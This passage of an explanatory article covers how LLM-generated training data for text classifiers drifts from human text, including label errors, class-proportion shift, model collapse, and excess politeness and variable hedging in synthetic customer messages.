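# Distributional drift and stylistic homogeneity in LLM-generated training data for classifiers

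## Training a classifier on machine-written text

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels. An email filter has two labels, spam and not spam, while a bank's help desk may need dozens, one for each reason customers write. The classifier learns from correctly labelled examples. People used to write those examples, and other people labelled them. Developers now often have the examples written by a large language model, which has learned from a vast body of text to predict how a text continues and can write a thousand complaints about a missing bank card in minutes. Researchers call the result synthetic text and the model that wrote it the generator.

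Synthetic text usually reads well, but it differs from what people write. It differs on average (it may be more polite, more hedged or more polished), and it also varies less, with fewer styles and fewer of the rare forms found in the tail of the distribution. Distributional drift is any difference between the distribution of synthetic text and that of the human text it stands in for. Stylistic homogeneity is one such difference, in which the synthetic text varies less in style than human text on the same task. Both can harm the classifier, because it has to classify messages written by people, and a rule that holds across the synthetic examples may fail on those messages.

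### The procedure, step by step

Suppose a bank wants to sort customer messages by intent, meaning what the customer wants done or answered. The developer first chooses the labels. BANKING77, a banking research corpus, has 77 labels, some of which are similar. For example, one covers the countries the bank supports, and another covers the places that accept its card.

The developer then prompts a generator for texts of each label. In zero-shot generation, the prompt contains only an instruction, such as "write a message from a customer whose card has not arrived". In few-shot generation, it also contains a few real messages with that label for the generator to imitate. According to the survey *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025), repeating a zero-shot prompt tends to produce generic texts with little diversity, while a few-shot prompt keeps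 the output on task but may lead the generator to repeat the patterns of the few examples. Some developers therefore vary the prompt, specifying a different topic or style for each request.

The raw output needs cleaning. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, removed texts too similar to the human data, as well as near-duplicates, which they found with MinHash, a fast way of estimating how much two texts overlap. To match the size of the human datasets, they often had to generate 3 to 25 times more examples.

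The developer uses the remaining examples to train a small classifier, typically by fine-tuning BERT or RoBERTa, language models that have already learned general patterns of English from unlabelled text. Fine-tuning continues that training on the labelled examples. The developer adds an output layer with one score per intent, and at each step the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that the correct intent receives a higher probability. The finished classifier is far smaller than the generator, so the bank can run it cheaply on every incoming message.

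The last step is to test the classifier on text that people wrote. A test on more synthetic text would mostly show how well the classifier has learned the generator's patterns. *SynthTextEval* (2025), a software package for evaluating synthetic text in high-stakes domains, trains classifiers on synthetic text and scores them on a real test set. The human text used for testing, called the human reference corpus, should also come from the setting where the classifier will be used, because people adjust their writing to their readers. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes a training set of 13,000 messages from chats between people and a test set of 1,357 messages that users sent to chatbots. Style and structure often differ between the two sets, although people wrote all the messages.

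### Reading the scores

Suppose the test set holds 1,000 human-written messages, 950 asking about balances and 50 reporting fraud. The classifier marks 40 messages as fraud and is right about 30 of them. Its precision for fraud, the share of its fraud labels that are right, is 30/40 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of actual fraud reports that it catches, is 30/50 = 0.60. F1 combines the two as 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67. The F1 for balance questions, calculated the same way, is 0.98.

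Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. In this example it is 0.83. Accuracy, the share of all messages labeled correctly, is 97 percent, even though the classifier misses two in five fraud reports. A classifier that never marked anything as fraud would still be 95 percent accurate, but its macro-F1 would be 0.49.

Castillo-López, Lombard and colleagues (2026), in *How DDAIR you?*, ran the banking example roughly as described. They gave Llama-3 8B, a small open model, a few real messages per intent, asked it for one new message at a time, and fine-tuned BERT on the real and synthetic messages together. With two real and ten synthetic examples per intent, BERT reached a macro-F1 of 59.3 out of 100 across the 77 intents. With five real examples it reached 72.1. The three extra messages served both as examples for the generator to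 imitate and as training data, so it is unclear how much of the 13-point gain came from each use.

Training a classifier on synthetic text alone can substantially reduce its accuracy. Lago and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to sort movie reviews into five grades of sentiment, a task where random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time if the grades were equally common. The model reached 58.1 percent accuracy with human training data and between 38.3 and 43.0 percent with synthetic data from four generators. The generators had 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and the gap may not be the same size for the largest models.

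### Why developers do it anyway

An obvious reason to train a classifier on machine-written text is that it costs less than human-labelled data. *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Li, Bonatti and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that human labels for 3,000 movie-review sentences would cost $221 to $300 and take about 1,000 minutes, while GPT-3 could generate as many labelled sentences for $14.37 in 46 minutes. Training on 6,000 generated sentences yielded 76 percent accuracy, compared with 88 percent for human data. The generation price and the generated sentences are from an early model, but the trade-off between cost and accuracy remains.

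Developers also use generators when they cannot share or keep the real messages. For example, a hospital can train a classifier on invented clinical notes that contain no patient's details. Few-shot generation can weaken this protection because the prompt contains real text, and Lago and colleagues found that generators sometimes produce near-copies of human examples.

Generated text can also help with rare classes. *AutoGeTS* (2025) deals with support tickets in industry, where some categories have very few examples and a company reorganisation can change the whole scheme of categories. A generator can supply a hundred texts for a category created last week, which no archive of human messages can do.

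Synthetic text is often most useful as a supplement to human-written examples. Li and colleagues generated 1,000 examples for each of six tasks with GPT-3.5, then added 100 human-written ones. The average score rose on all six tasks, including from 0.40 to 0.57 for classifying emotions in Twitter posts. When they already had 1,000 human-written examples, adding synthetic text improved the score by less than 5 percent on four tasks and not at all on the other two.

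### Three ways for the data to be wrong

Write p(x, y) for the probability that the bank receives a message x with intent y, and q(x, y) for the probability that the generation procedure produces that pair. Fine-tuning fits the classifier to q. The bank needs it to work on p. Either distribution splits into how often a text occurs and how likely each label is for that text:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

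The joint distribution also factors as p(x, y) = p(y) · p(x | y), where p(y) is how common an intent is and p(x | y) describes how people with that intent write. Generation matches this factorization, because the developer picks the label first and then asks for the text.

**The texts may differ**, meaning that the distribution of generated texts, q(x), does not match that of real texts, p(x). This is called covariate shift. For example, a customer might write "card??? still nothing", while the generator writes two polite sentences asking when the card might arrive. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a work on emotions in customer service, describes a general pattern in which synthetic text over-represents probable data points and under-represents improbable ones. Where q(x) is close to zero, the classifier has seen almost no training examples and must extrapolate.

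**The labels may be wrong**, so that q(y | x) differs from p(y | x). A generator asked for messages about supported countries may instead write a question about where shops accept the card. Castillo-López and colleagues estimated how often this happens using sentence encoders, models that turn texts into points in space so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They took the average position of each intent's real examples as its centre, and counted a synthetic message as ambiguous if its nearest centre belonged to another intent. With two of their three encoders, over 40 percent of the messages that Mistral 7B wrote for a hospital-receptionist corpus were ambiguous. The figure stayed under 20 percent on the banking corpus and on a general one with 150 intents.

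These counts can include correctly labelled messages, because each centre is based on only two to five messages and a good but unusual message can land far from it. The results of filtering suggest that this happened often. Dropping the ambiguous messages helped on the hospital corpus, in one setting raising macro-F1 from 75.7 to 81.3. On the banking corpus, with two real examples per intent and Llama-3 as the generator, it lowered macro-F1 from 59.3 to between 49.5 and 52.9, depending on the encoder. Having the generator rewrite the ambiguous messages instead raised macro-F1 slightly, to about 60.5. Filtering keeps messages that resemble the seed examples, so it probably reduces variety as well as error, and it can leave some intents with hardly any examples.

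**The class proportions may differ**, so that q(y) is not equal to p(y). This is called label-prior shift. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) treats it and covariate shift as factors that can be varied independently. Synthetic customer-service data often has this shift. For example, *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025) describes a large dataset from the company Bitext that is balanced across intents, whereas real help desks receive some intents more often than others.

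Balancing the classes in a training set changes what the classifier learns about individual words. Suppose 40 percent of fraud reports contain the phrase "I don't recognise", and 4 percent of other messages do. In a training set that is half fraud reports, a message with that phrase is a fraud report with probability 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.04), or 91 percent. At the bank, where fraud reports make up 5 percent of the mail, a message with the same phrase is a fraud report with probability (0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.04), or 34 percent. A classifier trained on the balanced set will therefore raise far too many false alarms at the bank, even if every training text is realistic and every label is correct.

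This fault is the easiest of the three to repair. A developer who knows the real proportions can reweight the examples or correct the classifier's probabilities afterwards. Checking labels takes more work, though a person can do it one message at a time. A fault in q(x) is harder to repair because no single message is wrong, and the problem appears only in the collection as a whole, where some things occur too often and others are missing.

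### Drift without homogeneity, and the reverse

Sentence length can illustrate the difference between drift and homogeneity. In a hypothetical task with normally distributed sentence lengths, human sentences have a mean of 15 words and a standard deviation of 10. Synthetic corpus A has a mean of 22 and the same standard deviation, while synthetic corpus B has the human mean but a standard deviation of only 4. A 35-word sentence is then (35 − 15)/10 = 2 standard deviations above the human mean, 1.3 above the mean of A and 5 above the mean of B.

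| Corpus | Mean | Standard deviation | Under 5 words | Over 35 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 15 | 10 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Synthetic A | 22 | 10 | 4.5% | 9.7% |
| Synthetic B | 15 | 4 | 0.6% | 0.00003% |

Corpus A has drifted from human text without becoming homogeneous. Its sentence lengths vary as much as those in human text, but their average is higher, so it has four times as many long sentences as human text and too few short ones. Corpus B is homogeneous. Its average sentence length matches that of human text, so checking the average would not reveal the problem, but only about one in 3.5 million of its sentences is over 35 words, compared with one in 44 in human text. Since drift covers any difference between the distributions, B has drifted too, but only in its spread.

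The normal curve exaggerates the loss of long sentences. It gives 7 percent of human sentences a length below zero, whereas real lengths cluster at the low end and trail off to the right. A lognormal curve has that shape. With the same means and standard deviations, it puts 4.5 percent of human sentences and 0.04 percent of sentences in B above 35 words. The share of these long sentences therefore falls by a factor of more than 100, compared with nearly 80,000 under the normal curve.

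Real generators have produced something close to corpus B. In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) gave language models the opening of real news and Wikipedia articles, asked them to write the rest, and compared the results with the originals. On a readability formula that estimates the school grade needed to follow a text, human news articles had a mean of 12.6 and a standard deviation of 8.2, while the versions by Llama-2, a 2023 model, had a mean of 12.7 and a standard deviation of 2.1. On Wikipedia, the mean rose from 10.8 to 12.4 and the standard deviation fell from 2.7 to 2.1. The news figure may overstate the narrowing, because the researchers calculated readability on uncleaned articles and scraping debris can inflate the human spread. They measured sentence length after cleaning and also found a shifted mean, less variation and a shorter tail.

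The measure of spread also matters. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) divides the standard deviation of sentence length by the mean and reports 0.334 for human-written abstracts, against 0.18 to 0.31 for model-written ones. More uniform sentences lower this ratio, but so does drift toward longer sentences, so a low ratio alone doesn't show which has happened. In the worked example, the ratio is 0.67 for human text and 0.45 for corpus A, although the two are equally spread out.

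*High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection* (Rezaei, Kovacevic et al., 2025) shows that a wrong average and a narrow spread both affect the error of linear models trained only on synthetic data, assuming that the rule linking features to labels is the same in real and synthetic data. When the features are uncorrelated and there are more examples than features, one term of the error sums each feature's real variance divided by its synthetic variance. A feature with the spread of corpus B contributes (10/4)² = 6.25 to that sum, while a feature with a matching spread would contribute 1. The shift in the mean enters through a separate term.

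Once the training set also contains enough real data, the mean drops out of the formula and only the difference in spread and correlation remains. This would make homogeneity the more persistent problem for anyone who mixes the two kinds of data. However, the real set must not be too small relative to the synthetic one, and a developer with 100 human messages and 1,000 synthetic ones may well not have enough. Rezaei and colleagues confirmed that matching the spread is useful for images, but whether this carries over to text is an open question.

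### Model collapse is something else

The loss of the tail first drew wide attention under the name "model collapse". *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2024) describes this effect in successive generative models, each trained on the output of earlier ones. In the early phase, a model loses information about the tail. In the late phase, it converges on a distribution that has little in common with the original, often with much less variance.

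They traced the process to three kinds of error that build up over the rounds. A finite sample can miss rare events, a model may not be flexible enough to represent the true distribution, and the training procedure may not find the best fit. Sampling error alone is enough to cause the process. If a phrase occurs in one message per thousand, the chance that it is missing from a sample of 1,000 messages is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. A model that exactly reproduces the frequencies in a sample without the phrase will give it a probability of zero, and later rounds cannot recover it.

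Shumailov and colleagues proved that when a model repeatedly fits a normal distribution to its own samples, the variance shrinks to zero while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Position* that these are two separate processes. The distance grows because the mean drifts randomly, and the shrinking variance does not contribute to that growth.

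The language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Each generation was trained on continuations generated by the previous one. Performance on human text fell noticeably when no original data was kept, but only slightly when each round kept a random 10 percent of it. The models generated the continuations with beam search, which looks for the most probable wording and so already favours common forms.

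Researchers disagree about how much model collapse threatens real systems. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, some of which contradict one another. They argued that the most alarming predictions assume developers discard all earlier data after each round, which nobody does, but they did take the threat to the tail of the distribution seriously. Later theory has not settled the dispute. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating real and synthetic data can prevent collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models, but that some models still collapse badly.

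Training a classifier on synthetic text does not create the feedback loop behind model collapse, because the classifier's labels are not added to a training set and the generator runs only once. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, reserve the term for degradation over many rounds of training generative models. But synthetic text can lack the tail of the human distribution after a single round. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024) compares human and synthetic text by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Human texts ranged from near 0 to over 100, while synthetic texts fell within the first quarter of the human distribution and had no long tail.

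Part of the cause is how generators choose words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities before the model draws a word. Xie and Hu note that a temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and removes rare events from the output. If two wordings have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 squares both and rescales them, so the rarer wording falls from one case in 10 to about one in 80. Another common setting, top-p, limits the draw to the most probable words whose combined probability reaches a chosen total. With a total of 0.9, the rarer wording never appears.

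Turning the temperature back up does not always widen the distributions. Ju and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and still got the narrow distributions described above. They suggest that the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, may affect how well it matches human text. Asking for "well-structured and informative" articles in the prompts may also have contributed, since a lot of human writing is neither well structured nor informative.

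## Politeness in human and machine-written text

Linguists usually study politeness with a framework from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's 1987 book *Politeness: Some Universals in Language Usage*. It assumes that people want others to like and approve of them, and also to leave them free to act. Positive politeness serves the first desire by building rapport, for example with compliments or interest in the other person. A bank customer might write, "You were so helpful last time." Negative politeness serves the second by reducing the imposition, for example with apologies, indirect requests or hedges such as "perhaps". The word "negative" does not imply rudeness. The same customer might write, "Sorry to trouble you, but could you possibly check my card?"

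A speaker can also hint at the point and leave room to deny it, which Brown and Levinson call going off record. Or the speaker can state it baldly, as in "Send my card".

### Why counting "please" is not enough

Researchers often measure politeness by counting markers such as "please", "thank you" and "sorry". These counts take little effort and are easy to repeat, but the same word can be courteous or curt depending on where it appears. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, used a list of strategies that treats "please" in the middle of a request as negative politeness, but classes sentences that begin with "Please" as blunt because they are commands. One reply in their data reads "Please for gods sake improve on these", which a marker count would score as polite.

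Counts of politeness markers also miss courtesy that has no fixed wording. Someone who disliked a friend's poem may say that it "wasn't terrible", or praise one line and not mention the rest, without using any marker.

### How people and models give feedback

Zhao and Hawkins used 208 scenarios in which someone asks for an opinion on a performance or piece of work, such as a presentation or a poem. Each scenario specifies how much the person replying liked it, from zero to three hearts. Most come from a 2020 study by Erica Yoon and colleagues and also specify whether that person wants to be informative, kind or both. Zhao and Hawkins added the rest, which state no goal. They asked 156 people to write replies to four scenarios each. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each answered all 208, with instructions to be as brief as possible.

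Human evaluators then compared the replies in pairs and preferred the model's in 66 percent of trials. The preference was strongest, at 72 percent, when the speaker's goal was to be informative. A developer who reads a sample of synthetic messages to check their quality may therefore see nothing wrong.

Two language models labelled the politeness strategies in each reply, and the researchers checked every label and corrected the wrong ones. People and models both used more positive politeness as the ratings rose. People also used less negative politeness when they had something positive to say, whereas the models kept hedging and softening even their praise.

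People and language models use slightly different mixes of politeness strategies. Zhao and Hawkins measured the difference with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. The divergence between people and models was 0.023, compared with about 0.006 for random splits of the same data. The labels are open to dispute, since GPT-4.1's first attempt at labeling differed from the corrected labels by 0.073.

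The clearest evidence of homogeneity comes from a multiple-choice version of the task with eight possible replies, from "It was terrible" to "It wasn't amazing". The researchers sampled each model 30 times per scenario at a temperature of 1. Human answers were spread over several options, while the models settled on a single one in most cases. Describing the speaker's gender, occupation and background in the prompt did not help, but model size made a large difference. GPT-4o's choices had a correlation of 0.75 with human ones, compared with only 0.17 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which is similar in size to many of the generators described earlier.

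The free replies are weaker evidence about spread. A simple classifier correctly identified the speaker's goal from about 70 percent of the models' replies and about 40 percent of people's replies (chance is 25 percent), which suggests that the models' replies were more stereotyped. But the three models ran at a temperature of 0, which always picks the most probable next word, so their replies would probably look more uniform than those of 156 people in any case.

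### Simulated customers

More evidence comes from simulated users, which are language models that play the customer when developers test a customer-service agent. Two studies from 2026 compared the messages that people and simulated users wrote for the same tasks, using τ-bench, a set of 165 airline and retail tasks.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks and asked them to write as they normally would. Politeness markers appeared in 39.2 percent of simulated user turns and 19.9 percent of human ones. The human rate ranged only from 15.6 to 24.0 percent across groups. Simulated and human messages were about equally long, so length does not explain the difference.

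The agent also used politeness markers more often with simulated users (52.0 percent of its turns) than with people (41.1 percent). When a model writes both sides of a dialogue, each side may therefore make the other more polite. That would be a problem for anyone training a classifier to spot bad service, because the most useful counterexamples include impolite or unconstructive operators, as *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* points out.

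Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people work through all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0 percent of turns contained a politeness marker, compared with 15.3 percent for people. Only 1.0 percent of GPT-4o's turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0 percent of human turns. These short turns, which leave little room for courtesy, cannot explain the gap. Even if none of the short human turns contained a marker, the rate in the longer ones would be about 22 percent (15.3 / 0.71).

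One task in the study was to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o wrote "Sure!" and gave the same details in a full sentence, then later thanked the agent for handling the request. When the agent pulled up the wrong booking in another task, the human customer wrote "Wrong reservation" more than once, while GPT-4o apologised and asked for help finding the right one.

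Newer models have not closed the gap. Zhou and colleagues scored 31 simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely their communication style matched that of people, combining politeness with features such as message length and punctuation. Separate groups of people scored 87.4 when compared with one another. GPT-4o scored 31.5, GPT-5.1 47.3 and the best simulator, Qwen3-235B, 60.8. Four models fine-tuned to imitate users or sound human scored 38 or lower. Newer models have since superseded even the most recent of these simulators.

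*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extreme figures. The researchers collected 2,124 conversations in which people planned trips, meals, gifts or courses of study with an AI assistant, and 1,856 in which a language model played the user. GPT-4o rated 99.84 percent of the simulated users as polite, but only 4.71 percent of the human users, and it rated almost all the other humans as neutral. Its politeness ratings matched a manual check 99.5 percent of the time. These figures are not comparable with the τ-bench ones, because each rating covers a whole conversation and the simulated users wrote almost five times as much per turn.

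In all three studies, people knew they were writing to a machine, and they might be more courteous to a human clerk. The τ-bench participants were also playing a part, with none of their own money at stake, so they had less reason to be angry than real customers would.

In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoided the role-playing problem by using real customer-service messages from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform that also sells goods. They gave each model a customer's profile, past behaviour and current situation, and asked it to predict what the customer would write. The models' messages were full of phrases such as "Could you" and "May I ask", while customers wrote "Refund", "Fake" and "Hurry up". Knowing the customer's history was evidently not enough to reproduce the customer's manner. The researchers had removed messages flagged as harmful,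 so the full set was probably ruder.

Most of these results show a shift in the average, but they don't establish that politeness varies less in synthetic text. A marker that appears in half of all turns has a higher variance than one that appears in 15 percent. Wang and colleagues put nearly all simulated users in one category, but they also put 95 percent of people in one category. Comparisons between individuals or groups would give better evidence of how much politeness varies. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites one such comparison, in which the differences between groups were smaller among simulated customers than among real ones.

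### Where the courtesy may come from

One possible cause of politeness in machine-written text is the later training that rewards answers people prefer. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han et al., 2025) compared group chats generated by eight models with chats between people. The models used fewer words of disagreement and negation, and their tone was more positive. In two datasets of rated answers of the kind used in this training, the preferred answers were also more positive than the rejected ones.

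This is only a correlation, and Zhao and Hawkins' results complicate it. Their evaluators preferred the models' replies, but politeness strategies did not differ significantly between preferred and rejected replies. Raters may be rewarding a pleasant tone in general, with the extra hedges and apologies as a side effect.

### Asking for less politeness

The obvious remedy is to tell the generator to be less polite. Zhou and colleagues tried a version of this on 50 tasks, with a new prompt that asked GPT-5-mini to vary its tone and formality, reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

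| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with a politeness marker | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns with a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Turns expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

The prompt closed about half of the politeness gap. It also doubled the rate of uncertainty, which had been close to the human level. Emotion became rarer, even though the instructions included expressing frustration. The simulator's overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Since the prompt changed many things at once, a narrower one might have done less damage.

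Seshadri and colleagues tested a narrower prompt, which limited the simulated customer to one or two politeness markers per conversation. They reported how well the agent's success with these simulated users matched its success with people, but not how far the politeness rate fell. The match improved for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants but worsened for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerians, so a single level of politeness does not suit every population.

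Showing the model real messages may not solve the problem either. *AutoSim* (2026) studied simulated users of a conversational search system, whose messages averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for real users. The paper tested a handwritten instruction to be terse, repeated automatic revision of the prompt, and examples of real terse messages. It then trained a classifier to tell simulated sessions from real ones. The classifier's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random simulated session as more likely to be simulated than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.85 or higher for every variant, and with the real examples it was 0.94, the same as with no changes. The classifier could use any difference between the sessions, so this result does not measure politeness alone.

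### From simulated customers to training data

The simulator studies tested ways of evaluating agents, and none used the simulated messages to train a classifier for a task such as spotting complaints. Their findings apply most directly to synthetic customer-service dialogues, which developers can produce in a similar way, with one model playing the customer and another the agent. Such dialogues will probably be too courteous unless the developer takes steps to prevent it.

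The findings come from simulated customers with a goal and a cooperative partner, so extending them to single messages written for a label is an inference. A classifier developer can ask for an angry complaint, and models will write hostile text when the task calls for it. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026) compares generated cyberbullying dialogues with authentic ones and finds that the generated ones keep the overall structure but distort how much of each behaviour occurs, who engages in it and how it develops over time.

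*Fill In The Gaps* (2024) contains an example of the same softening in classifier training data. A person tweeted at a games company, "When will u guys fix the jager glitch?" The generated version said that the glitch was affecting the customer's gameplay and ended, "Can you please fix it asap?" This is only one example. The prompt had also asked for a text slightly less typical of complaints than the original, which may account for some of the difference.

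### A classifier that has seen only courteous complaints

Suppose a shop wants to separate complaints from other messages, and a developer generates 1,000 of each. Every synthetic complaint contains a polite request such as "could you please", and so do half of the other synthetic messages. The word "broken" appears in 40 percent of complaints and 2 percent of other messages, in both the synthetic data and real mail. A customer then writes "kettle arrived broken".

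A naive Bayes classifier multiplies the evidence from each feature. The word "broken" is 20 times as common in complaints as in other messages, which correctly suggests that this message is a complaint. But the message has no courteous request, and in the training data that was true of 500 non-complaints and no complaints. The classifier adds one to each count to avoid multiplying by zero, so the missing request gives odds of 501 to 1 against a complaint. The combined odds are 20 to 501, which is a 4 percent chance that the message is a complaint. If the shop receives as many real complaints as other messages, and courtesy is equally common in both, the correct figure is 20/21, or 95 percent.

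The classifier can also mistake a harmless question for a complaint. It gives "Could you please tell me if you sell spare lids?" a 55 percent chance of being a complaint because courtesy is twice as common in the synthetic complaints as in the other messages, which outweighs the absence of "broken".

Courtesy misleads the classifier only because it differs between the two labels. If the generator had made every message courteous, the classifier would have learned nothing from courtesy and would have given the broken-kettle message the correct 95 percent chance of being a complaint. A few curt complaints would also help a lot. With 50 among the 1,000, the classifier would give that message a 67 percent chance. Curt complaints would not help with an off-record complaint such as "Fantastic service as always. Day nine, no parcel", which is neither courteous nor blunt. A fine-tuned language model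 combines features in more complex ways than naive Bayes and may be less fragile.

The original classifier would catch every complaint in a synthetic test set. But if only 15 percent of real complaints contain a courteous request, roughly the rate that Zhou and colleagues found for politeness markers in human text, it would catch only that share in use. A test on human text would reveal the failure, but *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey of models for medical conversations, found that such tests were still uncommon.

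## Hedging: why studies disagree

Some words that make a message courteous also make it less certain. A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "may", "perhaps" or "in my view", that weakens a writer's commitment to a claim. A booster, such as "clearly" or "definitely", strengthens it. In *Taking a stance*, Jiang and Hyland (2026) give two reasons for hedging: doubt about the claim and concern about its effect on the reader.

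A bank clerk who writes "The payment may have gone to your old account" is expressing uncertainty, and will drop the "may" after tracing the payment. A clerk who knows that a customer has filled in a form wrongly, and writes "You might want to check page two", is being courteous, a case of negative politeness. This clerk would keep the "might" because there was never any doubt about the form.

Hedges can express politeness or uncertainty, and the two uses can vary independently. With the standard prompt, Zhou and colleagues' simulated customer was far more polite than people but expressed uncertainty about as often as they did. Most studies of hedging count words, so they don't separate the two uses of a word like "might".

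Published studies have found both more and fewer hedges in synthetic text than in human text. A developer might expect only an excess, because chatbots have a reputation for hedging everything.

### Evidence that people hedge more

*Rhetorical distinctions* (Jiang and Hyland, 2025) compared argumentative essays by ChatGPT with essays by British university students. ChatGPT used fewer hedges, boosters and attitude markers (words such as "unfortunately" that show how the writer feels about a claim).

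Jiang and Hyland's 2026 paper compares 145 essays by GPT-4 with 145 by British students, on topics such as fox hunting and the lottery. They searched for the markers on a list Hyland published in 2005, then read every match and discarded words used in another sense, such as "may" when it gives permission. The students used 21.3 hedges per 1,000 words and GPT-4 used 7.5. The students also used more boosters, 9.9 against 3.0, so GPT-4 hedged less without being more emphatic.

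Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, studied live chats in which a persuader tried to steer a quiz taker toward a particular answer, sometimes a wrong one. The persuader was a human in 3,107 chats, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 3,414 and DeepSeek v3 in 3,598. The most successful human persuaders earned a bonus. People used roughly 40 percent more hedges per word than the models, which used more of the strongest amplifiers, such as "absolutely" and "completely". The researchers also used Hyland's list but did not check the sense of each match. The list includes "about", so "I know about that painting" would count as hedged.

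Khan, D'Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings*, used transcripts of staged meetings about designing a remote control. For each of 199 turns by the human project managers, they gave Llama 3.1 8B the preceding conversation and asked it to write the facilitator's next turn. The human turns contained 116 hedges in about 4,700 words, and Llama's contained 94 in about 7,700, so the project managers used about twice as many hedges per word.

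This is weak evidence. The researchers tested hedges together with a few words of empathy, and the difference did not meet their threshold for significance among the 73 pairs of similar length. Their selection of human turns may also have raised the human count, because a turn could qualify by having at least 12 words and a modal verb, and modal verbs include the hedges "might" and "could".

Research abstracts offer indirect evidence. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that a set of ten hedges became 22.8 percent rarer in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" held steady. Models may have removed the hedges while polishing the text, but researchers could also have changed how they write.

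### Evidence that models hedge more

Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compared 75 essays by GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 75 by human experts, from outlets such as *Aeon* and *The New Yorker*, and 75 by non-experts. The models' essays averaged 0.114 markers of "performed hesitancy" per sentence, about twice the rate in essays by experts (0.057) and non-experts (0.058).

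These markers, however, are phrases such as "deeply nuanced" or "it depends on how one defines causation", which sound cautious but do not identify what is uncertain. Bakhshi puts ordinary hedges such as "may" and "probably" in a separate class of "genuine" markers, together with references to evidence and even certainty words such as "clearly". The models scored 0.242 per sentence on that class, between the experts at 0.283 and the non-experts at 0.182. A language model assigned the labels, and Bakhshi did not formally establish that human coders would agree with them.

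A smaller study, *Hedges and Boosters in AI and Human Writing* (Shalevska, 2024), did find that ChatGPT used ordinary hedges more often than people. It counted five hedges ("possibly", "might", "may", "could" and forms of "seem") in 100 essays by ChatGPT-3.5 and 100 sample essays by people. ChatGPT used 5.4 per 1,000 words and people used 3.9. The study also counted five boosters, which appeared 32 times in the human essays and never in ChatGPT's.

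*Metadiscourse in ChatGPT-generated and human-written research articles in linguistics* (Pham, 2026) found a similar gap in another genre. Pham gave ChatGPT the topics of 100 published articles and asked for a 5,000-word article on each. Using Hyland's categories, Pham counted 3.4 hedges per 1,000 words in ChatGPT's articles and 2.1 in the published ones, with almost equal rates of boosters. ChatGPT's articles averaged only about 2,300 words, against 7,300 for the originals. If their methods and results sections were disproportionately short, discussion would take up more of the text, and that alone could raise the hedging rate.

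### Testing the explanations

**The list of markers** is a likely cause, because researchers disagree about what belongs on it. Shalevska counts the verb "claim" as a booster, Jiang and Hyland count it as a hedge, and Liu and colleagues count "largely" as both. "Would" makes up 36 percent of the students' hedges in Jiang and Hyland's data but is not on Shalevska's list. A single word can also decide a result. "May" makes up 84 percent of ChatGPT's hedges in Shalevska's data, and without it ChatGPT goes from hedging more than people to hedging less, with 0.8 hedges per 1,000 words compared with 2.4.

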